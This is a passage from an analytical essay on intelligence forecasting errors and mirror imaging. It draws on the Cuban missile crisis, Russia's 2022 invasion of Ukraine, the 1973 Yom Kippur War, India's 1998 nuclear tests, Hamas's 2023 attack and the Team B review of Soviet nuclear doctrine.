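The plan could succeed only if the missiles stayed secret until they were operational and Kennedy then accepted them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Khrushchev put the chance of each at 80%, so that his overall chance of success was 64%. An American analyst might agree about Kennedy but assume that Moscow expected U-2s to find the missiles early, and so put the chance of secrecy at only 25% and the overall chance at 20%. If both think that Khrushchev will act whenever the overall chance is above 50%, the analyst predicts restraint and Khrushchev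 sends the missiles, even though both give the same weight to victory and defeat.

Analysts in Washington made a similar mistake when they assumed that a government would act on what it knew. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, later told the broadcaster WGBH that most of his colleagues had ruled out missiles partly because they knew the United States would find them. The Soviets also knew about the U-2 and what its cameras could do. But Heitchue found that they made no attempt to hide the launch sites from the air, because Soviet units did not camouflage such sites at home and followed their usual procedure in Cuba.

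Evidence about Khrushchev's motives also suggests that his beliefs help explain his decision to place missiles in Cuba. After the crisis, Kent guessed that Moscow had seen American resolve soften when Washington accepted setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, disagreed. He argued that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive and mainly feared that it would invade Cuba, while offsetting the American nuclear lead was a secondary motive. In Smith's account, Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were working.

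Other Soviet recollections describe Khrushchev as unimpressed by Kennedy. Khrushchev's assistant Fyodor Burlatsky said in 1988 that Khrushchev had thought Kennedy too young and too intellectual to make decisions well in a crisis. Khrushchev could have believed both that the United States would attack a weak neighbor and that Kennedy would back away from nuclear missiles. Historians still disagree about how much weight each motive deserves, and Heitchue cited the defense of Cuba, the nuclear imbalance and Soviet prestige together as motives.

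On any of these accounts, the estimate was largely right to conclude first that Moscow wanted to deter an American attack on Castro. The drafters then wrongly assumed that nuclear missiles would defeat this purpose. Kent conceded that they had never argued the opposite case, that Moscow might think long-range missiles would deter an invasion even better than conventional arms would.

They may also have underestimated how bad Khrushchev thought it would be to do nothing. The estimate called the threat to Castro what "the Cubans and the Soviets conceive to be a danger", but the danger was real. For months the US government had been running Operation Mongoose, a covert program to overthrow Castro, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had called it the administration's top priority. Even a cautious leader will accept a lower chance of success if he expects to lose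 an ally by doing nothing.

How the crisis ended is the best evidence of Khrushchev's values. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22 and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Six days later Khrushchev agreed, in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Once he understood the American response, he behaved much like the cautious leader Kent's staff had described. Kent took some comfort from this and wrote that the misjudgment had received a kind of validation after the fact.

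Despite his retreat, Khrushchev may well have been somewhat bolder than the estimate supposed. A leader more afraid of nuclear war would have wanted much better evidence before relying on secrecy, and Khrushchev seems not to have planned for what he would do if the Americans found the missiles early. But most of the error lay in his beliefs about the American response, so this famous case is mainly one of bad information rather than a strange attitude to risk.

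### How McCone got it right

John McCone, the CIA's director, expected Soviet missiles in Cuba from August onward. He was a businessman with no background in intelligence, and in September he sent cables from his honeymoon on the French Riviera disagreeing with his own agency. Some later accounts say he reached his conclusion by asking what he would do in Khrushchev's place. If so, he was right because he assumed Khrushchev thought as he did, while the agency's experts were wrong, and the case against mirror imaging would need some revision.

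McCone's papers in the CIA's *Prelude to Crisis* show that he reasoned differently, starting from what the Soviets had done and looking for a purpose that would justify the expense. On August 23 he questioned why they needed such extensive anti-aircraft defenses, unless it was so that they could conceal medium-range missiles. On September 10 he cabled that he found it hard to explain such costly measures any other way, and that they seemed to exceed the defenses Moscow had given most of its satellites.

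This reasoning assumes that Moscow did not waste money, a version of the rational-actor assumption, but not that Moscow wanted what an American would want. Cline similarly recalled McCone thinking that there had to be something big in the buildup for the Soviet Union, and that missiles able to shoot down a U-2 made most sense as protection for something the U-2 would otherwise see.

American practice did influence McCone twice. According to Lehman, he told officials on August 10 that Moscow could justify missiles in Cuba by pointing to American missile bases in countries such as Italy and Turkey. On September 16 he cabled that he had seen American Thor missiles installed in Britain and Jupiters in Italy, and could imagine the Soviets packaging a missile and its equipment so that a unit was ready within hours of clearing a site. The first comparison came closer to considering the Soviet point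 of view, while the second concerned engineering, where one country's experience is often a fair guide to another's.

On September 20, after reading the estimate's conclusions, he added that a missile base would give Moscow a valuable bargaining position on other disputes, so Moscow "might take unexpected risks" to get one. He accepted his analysts' claim that the step would be riskier than anything Moscow had done before, but he asked what prize could make it worthwhile, while they had treated the size of the risk as a reason to stop looking for a motive.

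Neither these documents nor McCone's later testimony shows him asking what he would do if he were Khrushchev. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with John McCone* (1986), he stressed that he was "quite in the minority" and had no hard intelligence. Heitchue attributed McCone's view to instinct and fear. That understates the argument in McCone's cables, though he had no direct evidence of missiles.

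McCone's argument that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to hide nuclear ones was weaker than its success suggests. Moscow had promised or delivered the same type of anti-aircraft missile to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq, and it was not hiding nuclear missiles in any of them. The estimators replied to McCone that the sites in Cuba had a more reasonable explanation than concealment. Lehman's reconstruction later supported McCone up to a point, because the first anti-aircraft sites went up around the areas where the nuclear missiles were to go. But their radars came on only in late October, too late to prevent discovery, since a U-2 had photographed the launch site almost two weeks earlier.

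McCone's specific forecast also changed, from a hunch about portable short-range missiles on September 7 to a worry about medium-range ones three days later. He had wanted stronger action against Castro since August, including an invasion if other measures failed, so he had less reason than others to doubt an alarming interpretation. Still, his question about what the defenses were for was a good one, and the agency should have pursued it. A scholarly study of the crisis that Smith mentions was too dismissive in concluding that McCone's dissent held no interesting general lesson. But one correct forecast cannot show that his method would do better than Kent's over many cases.

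McCone had predicted Khrushchev's gamble, and once the missiles were found, he was confident that Khrushchev would back down rather than fight. A misjudgment of the Americans explains both the gamble and the retreat much better than recklessness does.

### The same troops and opposite forecasts in Ukraine

By mid-February 2022 the United States estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, including the separatist forces it backed. Other governments could see the buildup in satellite photographs, so they had the evidence about weapons that analysts had lacked in September 1962. They disagreed about what Vladimir Putin meant to do with the forces.

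In March 2022, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that the Americans had correctly said Russia would attack. French intelligence, he explained, had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Moscow had other options. General Éric Vidaud, the head of French military intelligence, lost his job within weeks.

The French reasoning was defensible. A common rule of thumb among military planners is that occupying a hostile country takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Ukraine's population of around 40 million, that comes to 800,000, more than four times the force Russia had assembled. Using that force to threaten Ukraine, or for a limited attack in the east, seemed more sensible. In 2023, the political scientists Jonas Driedger and Mikhail Polianskii studied experts' published predictions and found the same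 kind of cost-benefit argument behind forecasts that Russia would not invade.

The German position is harder to classify. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that he did not think Russia had yet decided to attack. That may have been true then, since President Biden waited until February 18 to say he was convinced that Putin had decided. But Kahl was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road, which suggests that he did not expect it that morning.

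Ukrainian officials disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, warned publicly in November 2021 that Russia was preparing to attack early in 2022. The defense minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told parliament in January that Russia had not formed the strike force it would need. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that Western warnings were spreading panic. He later told *The Washington Post* that open preparation for war would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month and might have helped Russia take the country faster. His public statements are therefore poor evidence of what he privately believed, and so of mirror imaging.

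The American and British services reached a better answer partly because they had more information about Russian plans. For months they shared their conclusions more freely than the sources behind them, and many Europeans wanted proof because they remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The two countries also paid closer attention to what Putin believed. In November 2021 Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, a former ambassador to Russia, to Moscow. Burns later said that he had not thought Putin's decision was irreversible, but that Putin seemed convinced he was losing his chance to control Ukraine's future.

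In January 2022 Britain said that Moscow was looking for a pro-Russian politician to lead a government in Kyiv. A government choosing another country's leader expects to take the capital quickly and to find enough people there who will cooperate. Anyone who believed the report had a reason to set aside the calculation about 800,000 troops, because Putin was evidently not making it.

American officials then underestimated Ukraine's resistance. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to senators in March that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this a bad assessment. The French judged the cost of the war more accurately than the Americans did, though they were less accurate about whether Russia would start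 it. Overrating the Russian army may have made the American forecast of an invasion easier to believe, since invading seems more reasonable if the war will be over in three days.

### What Putin wanted and what he believed

Kent's four assumptions also distinguish the possible causes here. Putin was sane, and in a long essay in July 2021 he had explained why he thought Russians and Ukrainians were one people. He consulted very few others. At a televised meeting of his security council three days before the invasion, he corrected the head of foreign intelligence for stumbling over his answer. Burns told Congress in March 2022 that Putin's circle of advisers had been shrinking and that questioning his judgment did not help anyone's career.

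Putin received correspondingly bad information. Burns thought Putin had gone to war believing that Ukraine was weak and easily intimidated, that European leaders were distracted, that Russia's reserves would protect it from sanctions, and that its modernized army could win quickly with little loss. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a defense institute in London, reported in November 2022 that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in ten days. Putin greatly overestimated his chance of success, and French analysts had assumed that he shared their lower estimate.

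Up to this point the Ukraine case resembles Cuba, but the two leaders acted differently after discovering their mistakes. Khrushchev backed down within two weeks of the missiles' discovery. By April 2022 Putin knew that Ukraine would fight, that Europe would arm it and that his army could not take Kyiv. He withdrew from the north but kept fighting, and that September he called up 300,000 reservists and declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. In 2026 the CIA's director was still predicting that Russia would not end the war that winter.

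Putin has knowingly accepted enormous losses for years, so he probably values his goal more than the French analysts supposed, or minds the losses less. They seem to have misjudged his values as well as the information he had. But his persistence is imperfect evidence of his values, because stopping a war can be more dangerous for a ruler than never starting one, and he may be fighting on partly because of what defeat would mean for him at home. He might have stayed out of Ukraine if his advisers had told him the truth in 2021.

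The two errors would have called for different responses. If Putin invaded because he was misinformed, Western governments could have helped most by convincing him that Ukraine would resist, which was difficult while their own generals expected Kyiv to fall. If he invaded because of his values, better information would have changed his plan of attack more than his decision, and probably only a larger opposing force or a settlement he preferred to war would have stopped him.

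## Misjudging what a rival wants: Egypt in 1973, India in 1998 and Hamas in 2023

Khrushchev and Putin overrated their chances. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, was more realistic when he attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. He knew he could not destroy the Israeli army or drive it out of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. He wanted to put troops across the Suez Canal and keep them there long enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to step in and restart negotiations. Israeli intelligence had correctly concluded that Egypt could not win a war, but it inferred from this that Egypt would not start one.

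An analyst who mistakes a rival's aim also calculates the odds of the wrong outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Egypt had a 5% chance of retaking the Sinai and a 50% chance of holding a strip of land beyond the canal, and that Sadat would attack if his chance of success was above 30%. An analyst who thinks success means retaking the Sinai would predict peace, but Sadat would attack because holding the strip is enough for him.

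### Egypt and "the conception"

On the day of the attack, about 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts along the canal faced five Egyptian infantry divisions, while Syria attacked in the north. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, about 80% of the Israeli army were reservists, and planners relied on intelligence to give them at least two days' warning to mobilize. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, warned at about 4:30 that morning that the attack would come at six in the evening, but it came at about two in the afternoon.

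The Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli government appointed to investigate, blamed above all the analysts' "obdurate adherence" to a theory known as the conception. According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Because the analysts trusted the conception, they explained an unprecedented troop buildup as defensive in Syria and as an exercise in Egypt. The commission also criticized Zeira for promising that he could always give warning in time.

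The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes meetings ten months earlier at which ministers and generals discussed the danger. Zeira put the chance of Egypt trying to cross the canal at "close to zero" and told the cabinet that opening fire would be "an illogical act" for Egypt. The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted this estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things." Prime Minister Golda Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

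But Elazar also told the cabinet that Egypt might fight because the diplomatic stalemate would continue without a dramatic act. Meir gave much the same reason. Both knew Sadat's likely motive and still thought that acting on it would be illogical, which makes sense only if they were judging a war by its military result. Zerach Warhaftig, the minister of religious affairs, disagreed, saying that in the long run the Egyptians were behaving very logically.

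The Israelis also found the existing situation much easier to live with than Sadat did. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, published by INSS, a security research institute in Tel Aviv, shows how content they were. In February 1973 Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that everything in the Middle East was fine. In July Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, told senior officials that the superpowers' improving relations made war less likely. Sadat, meanwhile, faced student protests and unrest in the army, and the "year of decision" he had promised his people had passed without a decision. As in the worked example in the first section, a leader who finds the present intolerable will accept worse odds than an outsider expects.

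### A good source whose reports went out of date

Much of the conception came from Ashraf Marwan, who had been selling secrets to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, since about 1970. He was the son-in-law of Egypt's previous president and a trusted aide to Sadat. Brookings recounts that Marwan supplied Egyptian war plans and reported that Sadat would not attack without long-range bombers and Scud missiles. The bombers would hit Israeli airfields, and the Scuds would deter Israel from bombing Cairo by threatening Tel Aviv. Analysts who believed Marwan were not mirror imaging, because they had excellent evidence of what Egypt's leaders thought.

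But Sadat then decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, under the cover of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles that could protect troops a few miles beyond the canal. Kipnis (2023) describes this war as a fallback. In February 1973 Sadat opened a secret channel to Kissinger, and prepared the army in case his peace initiative failed. After April, Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now thought the anti-aircraft missiles would be enough. Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad, later said he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Zeira denied it.

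A false alarm made the old theory harder to give up. In April 1973 Marwan warned that war would begin in mid-May. Military intelligence disagreed, but Israel called up some reserves anyway. No attack came, and the analysts took this as proof that they understood Egypt. Yet much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal after the Egyptian exercise ended.

The analysts' treatment of Marwan's own conditions is hard to explain if they were simply slow to update a belief that had once been true, although the evidence above could support that explanation.

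In the spring Marwan had reported that Libyan and Algerian aircraft of the kind Sadat wanted were on their way to Egypt, and by August the Soviet Union had delivered a brigade of Scuds. If the forecast had depended on Egypt lacking these weapons, their arrival should have weakened it. The analysts could reply that Egyptian crews were still training on the Scuds and that the aircraft were few. But they kept rating the probability of war as low until the last day, which suggests they also believed that a country sure to lose would not fight.

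Egypt's deception helped sustain the mistake. Its planners disguised the attack as an annual exercise and told almost nobody. Of the captured Egyptian soldiers Israel later questioned, 95% had learned of the war only that morning.

### What American analysts knew about Sadat's aims

American intelligence agencies made the same forecast without relying on Marwan. On the day the war began, they wrote that for Egypt "a military initiative makes little sense at this critical juncture." In their own post-mortem that December, they found that the evidence of a coming attack had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate," according to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013).

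Richard Shryock, who helped run the post-mortem program, set out the analysts' reasoning in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975* (Shryock, 1977). The analysts believed that an attack would end in disaster for the Arabs, that any rational man could see this, and that Sadat and the Syrian leader Hafez al-Assad were rational men, so neither would attack. Shryock wrote from memory and press reports, but documents the CIA later released fit his account. The argument leaves out what the two leaders wanted, since a rational man may start a war he expects to lose if it gets him something he values more than peace.

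Shryock's "biggest mystery" was that some American analysts had already understood this. On May 31, 1973, the State Department's intelligence bureau put the chance of war by autumn at better than even. In its memo (National Security Archive, 2013), the bureau argued that Sadat would fight to make the great powers intervene, without any specific military objective. Roger Merrick, who wrote the memo, later explained that Sadat had run out of political alternatives and was in an intolerable position. According to a National Intelligence Estimate that May, if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains."

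In *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*, the historian Dina Rezk (2017) uses such documents to challenge the standard account. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that Western analysts had not taken seriously the idea of "starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect." Rezk argues that they understood Sadat's aims very well but underestimated his army. Two years before the war, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee suggested that Sadat might try limited military action to draw in the United States. In March 1973 the British defense attaché in Egypt guessed that such an attack would cross the canal and advance about 12 kilometers, but he thought Egypt could not carry out any major operation with much success. That July, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency stated flatly in a joint study that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force.

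Rezk traces this low opinion partly to prejudice. A 1971 CIA handbook showed ethnocentrism rather than mirror imaging when it claimed that the Arab soldier lacked the "physical and cultural qualities" needed for effective military service.

Her evidence is convincing about the spring of 1973 but less so about October. If Egypt was prepared to fight despite the military consequences, its weakness should not have reassured anyone, yet the analysts expected peace because of it. Some argued that a crushing defeat would bring Sadat down and so defeat his political aims too, but the State Department's bureau had thought the risk worth taking from his point of view. By the autumn, most analysts had gone back to asking whether Egypt could win.

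Sadat's calculation proved sound. By the ceasefire, Israeli troops had crossed the canal and encircled an Egyptian army, but the CIA reported on October 19 that the war had greatly strengthened his political position. Negotiations followed, and Egypt recovered all of the Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty.

### India's nuclear tests

American officials knew in 1998 that India could explode a nuclear device, since it had done so in 1974. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office that March after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons." On May 11 India carried out three nearly simultaneous underground tests at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and the American government learned of them afterwards. The CIA's director, George Tenet, said, "We did not get it right. Period," according to Best's report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence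 and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998).

Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out why. Jeremiah's report remained secret, but he described his findings at a press conference on June 2. His main conclusion was that intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed that the BJP "would behave as we behave." They expected its leaders to treat the manifesto as Western politicians supposedly treat theirs, and to drop awkward promises once they saw how hard governing was. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits in order to test. Jeremiah thought they should have asked what Indians' security needs and national pride would lead them to do.

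In fact, the BJP was "dead serious." Jeremiah thought its leaders were in a hurry because their previous government had lasted only 13 days, and they now depended on a coalition of 14 parties. Such a fragile government had reason to act before it fell, though an American might have expected it to avoid risks.

The assumption about manifestos was a poor description of Western politics too. Political scientists who compare promises with later policy have found that governing parties in Western democracies usually carry out most of their pledges at least in part, although coalitions carry out fewer. Part of the officials' error was that they projected a mistakenly cynical view of their own politics.

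Some evidence did suggest that India would not test. In late 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations for a test at Pokhran, Washington protested, and India called it off. When the BJP took power, its leaders told American officials that they planned a full review of national security and would do nothing hasty. Atal Behari Vajpayee, the new prime minister, was a moderate by his party's standards. The forecast was therefore based partly on projection and partly on a reasonable inference from what India had done under an earlier government.

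India's concealment is the best alternative explanation for the surprise, and the American protest of 1995 made that concealment easier. The US ambassador had shown Indian officials satellite pictures of the site, from which they learned what American analysts looked for. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) describes how, before the 1998 tests, crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by dawn, netting hid the shafts, and scientists traveled under false names and wore military clothing at the site. Clark also says India prepared a decoy missile launch on the opposite coast to draw the satellites away, but Jeremiah gave this story little credence. Jeremiah said American failure and Indian success contributed about equally to the surprise.

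Other weaknesses were unrelated to India's deception. One analyst was regularly assigned to the task, the United States had few human sources, and its agencies collected more pictures than they could examine. Jeremiah's team of ten analysts, working for five days with hindsight, found signs that might have suggested a test. But expectations affect how an agency uses its staff. Officials who thought a test unlikely had little reason to watch Pokhran constantly, and infrequent coverage made India's precautions more effective.

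The surprise of 1974 shows that agencies can miss an Indian test without misreading India's aims. About 20 months beforehand, they had estimated that India could test at almost any time and might do so. In *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (Intelligence Community Staff, 1974), reviewers mainly blamed the low priority of the subject and poor communication between analysts and intelligence collectors. In 1998 Jeremiah found similar practical failings, but also a belief about what Indian politicians would do.

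That belief was common outside government too. Jeremiah recommended consulting more outside experts, but Best quotes one who wrote that spring in *Foreign Affairs* that the BJP was unlikely to antagonize the United States "by going openly nuclear." This scholar did not need secret reassurances or doctored satellite pictures to reach the same conclusion as the CIA.

India's leaders may also have expected sanctions to do less economic damage than Americans did. President Clinton imposed the sanctions that American law required, but Congress let him waive many of them within months. The BJP could have cared as much about trade as Washington supposed and still have thought the tests worth it. Jeremiah doubted that an earlier warning would have helped. He thought American pressure had probably prevented a test in 1995 and 1996, but that the new government would have gone ahead despite it.

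### Hamas and the belief that Israel had deterred it

On October 7, 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed Gaza since 2007, broke through the Israeli border fence. They and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Six days earlier, Tzachi Hanegbi, Israel's national security adviser, had told a radio interviewer that Hamas was "very, very restrained" and understood the consequences of further defiance.

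Hanegbi was expressing the general view. Israeli intelligence believed that a war in May 2021 had gone badly for Hamas, and that its leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, now preferred to rebuild the economy and strengthen his rule. Israel let in money from Qatar and gave about 18,000 Gazans permits to work in Israel, on the theory that Hamas would not want to lose these benefits. The policy seemed to work. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and again in May 2023. Riots at the border in September 2023 died down as Israel reopened the crossing to workers.

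*The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had also obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year in advance and code-named it "Jericho Wall." The roughly 40-page document described a rocket barrage, drones to disable cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Much of this happened on October 7. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had rehearsed an attack that closely resembled the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. One person in the exchange reminded the others that a scenario had also seemed imaginary in 1973.

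The Israeli military published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025. The investigators concluded that intelligence officers had wrongly seen Sinwar as a pragmatist who did not want a major war, and had dismissed the attack plan as unrealistic. The officers had also misread the war of 2021, which Hamas regarded as a success. They had planned for a ground raid at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas crossed at more than 60. The night before the attack, intelligence officers noticed several warning signs, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, but found harmless explanations for them.

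In November 2025 a panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, published its review of these inquiries and judged some of them inadequate. It blamed a long-standing failure across the military and found that intelligence officers had exceptionally good information but gave no warning.

The underlying assumption was that a movement responsible for two million people would put their living standards, and its own survival in office, ahead of war with a much stronger enemy. Khalil al-Hayya, a senior Hamas leader, denied this in an interview a month after the attack, saying that Hamas's goal was "not to run Gaza and to bring it water and electricity." He had an obvious reason to present the destruction of Gaza as something Hamas had knowingly accepted. But minutes of Hamas meetings, which Israeli troops captured and *The New York Times* described in 2024, show its leaders planning a major attack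 from early 2022. They hoped to draw in Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and to disrupt the improvement in relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia.

The same minutes also support the best alternative explanation, which is that Hamas deceived Israel. Hamas's leaders had deliberately stayed out of the smaller fights to keep Israel convinced "that Hamas in Gaza wants calm." Israeli analysts were therefore relying on evidence, some of which Hamas had manufactured. An observer with no preconceptions might also have concluded from two years of restraint that Hamas preferred quiet. The analysts' mistake was to keep that conclusion after they obtained a detailed plan and saw Hamas rehearse it.

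Israel's low opinion of Hamas's abilities explains much of this error. The colonel who dismissed the July warning doubted that Hamas could carry out the plan, and Israel had recently finished an expensive barrier of sensors, fences and underground walls. If Hamas could not carry out a mass invasion, it hardly mattered whether it wanted to. Politics also had an influence, because successive governments had chosen to contain Hamas rather than remove it. Officials who admitted that Hamas was preparing for war would have had to admit that this policy was failing. Such a motive would make the error partly wishful thinking. The error persisted even though military intelligence had kept a devil's-advocate unit since the 1973 war.

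Hamas's leaders may also have misjudged their prospects. Hezbollah began firing on northern Israel the day after the attack but did not invade, and Iran stayed out of the initial fighting. If Sinwar had expected both to join in fully, he would have thought the attack more likely to succeed than Israeli analysts did, and his aims may be only part of why he made a choice they did not expect.

### What the three cases share

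In all three cases the rival had revealed what it wanted. Sadat told *Newsweek* in the spring of 1973 that the time had come for a shock, the BJP published a manifesto, and Israel had Hamas's plan. Officials discounted this evidence because the harm the rival would suffer by acting seemed to outweigh what it would gain. Each rival had also recently held back, Egypt in May 1973, India in 1995 and Hamas as late as May 2023. Officials took this restraint as evidence of what the rival wanted. It could equally have meant that the rival was not ready, or that it had yielded to pressure that a later government would resist.

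India is the clearest example of mirror imaging. In the other two cases, analysts also doubted that the rival could carry out the attack, and that doubt alone might have led them to predict peace. India clearly could test, so the forecast depended on whether its leaders would choose to. Jeremiah also found that officials had judged those leaders by their own idea of how Western politicians behave. Egypt is a weaker example because Israel's theory began with accurate secret reports, and Hamas is weaker because it spent two years creating the impression that Israeli analysts accepted. The main doubt about the Indian case is that India had backed down in 1995, which gave Washington some reason to expect it to do so again.

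## Assuming a shared nuclear doctrine: Team B and what Soviet officers later said

The longest American argument about mirror imaging concerned nuclear war with the Soviet Union. By the mid-1960s most strategists in Washington believed that such a war would destroy both countries, and that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring it. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, each side needs enough weapons to destroy the other's cities and industry even after suffering a surprise attack. Any more than that add little.

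Americans disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought the same way. If they did, they would eventually stop building missiles and would have good reason to sign arms control agreements. If they instead believed that the better-prepared side could win a nuclear war, they would keep building, and might take more risks as their forces grew.

### The missiles that analysts did not expect

Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* shows that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were often wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Garthoff had drafted some of the early estimates himself and later helped negotiate arms control agreements. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, US intelligence agencies forecast that it could have up to 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by mid-1961, but it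 had only four by then.

The agencies then made the opposite mistake. In 1964 they wrote that they did not believe Moscow aimed to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, and forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970. The Soviets had 1,371 by then, and the United States had 1,054. Air Force intelligence dissented because it expected more, but even its forecast was no higher than 900. The estimators had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a satisfactory deterrent, for which a few hundred well-protected missiles would be enough.

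This looks like mirror imaging, but the analysts had projected American theory onto Moscow instead of American practice. The United States had not stopped at a few hundred missiles either. It had built more than 1,000 ICBMs while also thinking mainly about deterrence, so Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the estimators did not expect Moscow to want parity. A forecast based on what the United States had done would have been better. Officials made a similar mistake about Indian election promises in 1998.

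### How the experiment was set up

By 1975 the estimates described a vigorous Soviet buildup, but they still seemed too relaxed to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford that August. CIA director William Colby put the idea off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

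The board and the CIA set up three outside panels. One studied Soviet air defenses, another studied Soviet missile accuracy, and the third studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its other members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired Army general; Paul Nitze, a veteran Cold War policymaker; and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency.

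Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says openly that the organizers chose experienced analysts who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The panel had the same secret data as the official estimators and at most twelve weeks to work through it. Its task was to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates said. It was not asked to consider the case that they were less threatening.

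Sherman Kent, who had defended the Cuba estimate, and Andrew Marshall, the head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, were among the experts who briefed the panel. Marshall later sponsored the best test of the panel's conclusions.

### Team B's argument

Team B began by pointing out that Americans learned about the closed Soviet Union mainly from satellites and listening devices, which showed its weapons in detail but revealed little about why it wanted them. The panel complained that the agencies had written more about each Soviet ICBM than about why Moscow was building such a force at all.

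Team B reasoned that analysts cannot interpret a count of missiles without some idea of what the missiles are for. Analysts who do not state a purpose will still assume one, probably the purpose their own country has for its missiles. Team B called this mirror imaging and judged it "perhaps the single gravest cause" of misreading Soviet objectives.

The panel thought that Americans, living in a commercial and democratic society long safe from attack, had come to see war as abnormal, military spending as a burden and rising living standards as the purpose of government. It thought they were likely to project this outlook onto the Soviets, and it found the same outlook in the estimates, which portrayed a Soviet Union that armed for defense, reacted to American programs, would be content with parity and would then prefer to spend more on its civilians.

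Team B thought Soviet sources pointed to a different outlook. Soviet military writers followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as an instrument of politics, and they regarded nuclear weapons as one instrument among many. They compared the two sides by a "correlation of forces" that included economic strength, political power and morale. The panel acknowledged that some Soviet thinkers had considered the Western view of nuclear war while Khrushchev was in power, but believed that traditionalists had won that debate later in the 1960s. It took their writings seriously because it thought Communist leaders could not mislead their own officials, who treated official statements as instructions.

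Finally, the panel compared the writings with what the Soviet Union had built. Civil defense shelters, protected command posts and large, increasingly accurate missiles made sense if Moscow meant to fight a nuclear war and survive it. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders preferred to avoid such a war but wanted the ability to win one. It warned that they might expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

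This forecast depended on how Team B explained past Soviet caution. The estimates described Soviet leaders as prudent by nature, whereas Team B thought they had held back only because they were weaker. The record of caution could not settle the matter because it fit both explanations. Suppose Soviet leaders put their chance of winning a confrontation at 20%. They would hold back whether they required an 80% or a 40% chance before acting. But if new weapons raised the chance to 50%, leaders who required only 40% would act.

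### Where the argument was weak

The first two premises still look sound. The problems began with the evidence for what Soviet leaders believed. Team B relied on military writings and official pronouncements, and it discounted Soviet spokesmen's more moderate statements to Westerners as attempts to influence foreign opinion. That suspicion was sometimes fair, but it meant that almost nothing a Soviet official said could count against the panel's view.

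The panel treated missing evidence in a similar way. American missile submarines were the weapons most likely to survive a Soviet attack, so a reliable method of finding them would have transformed the nuclear balance. According to the estimates, the Soviet Union had little chance of developing one within ten years. Team B replied that the Soviets had spent so much on research into methods that did not use sound that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." It suggested that they might already have deployed one without Americans noticing.

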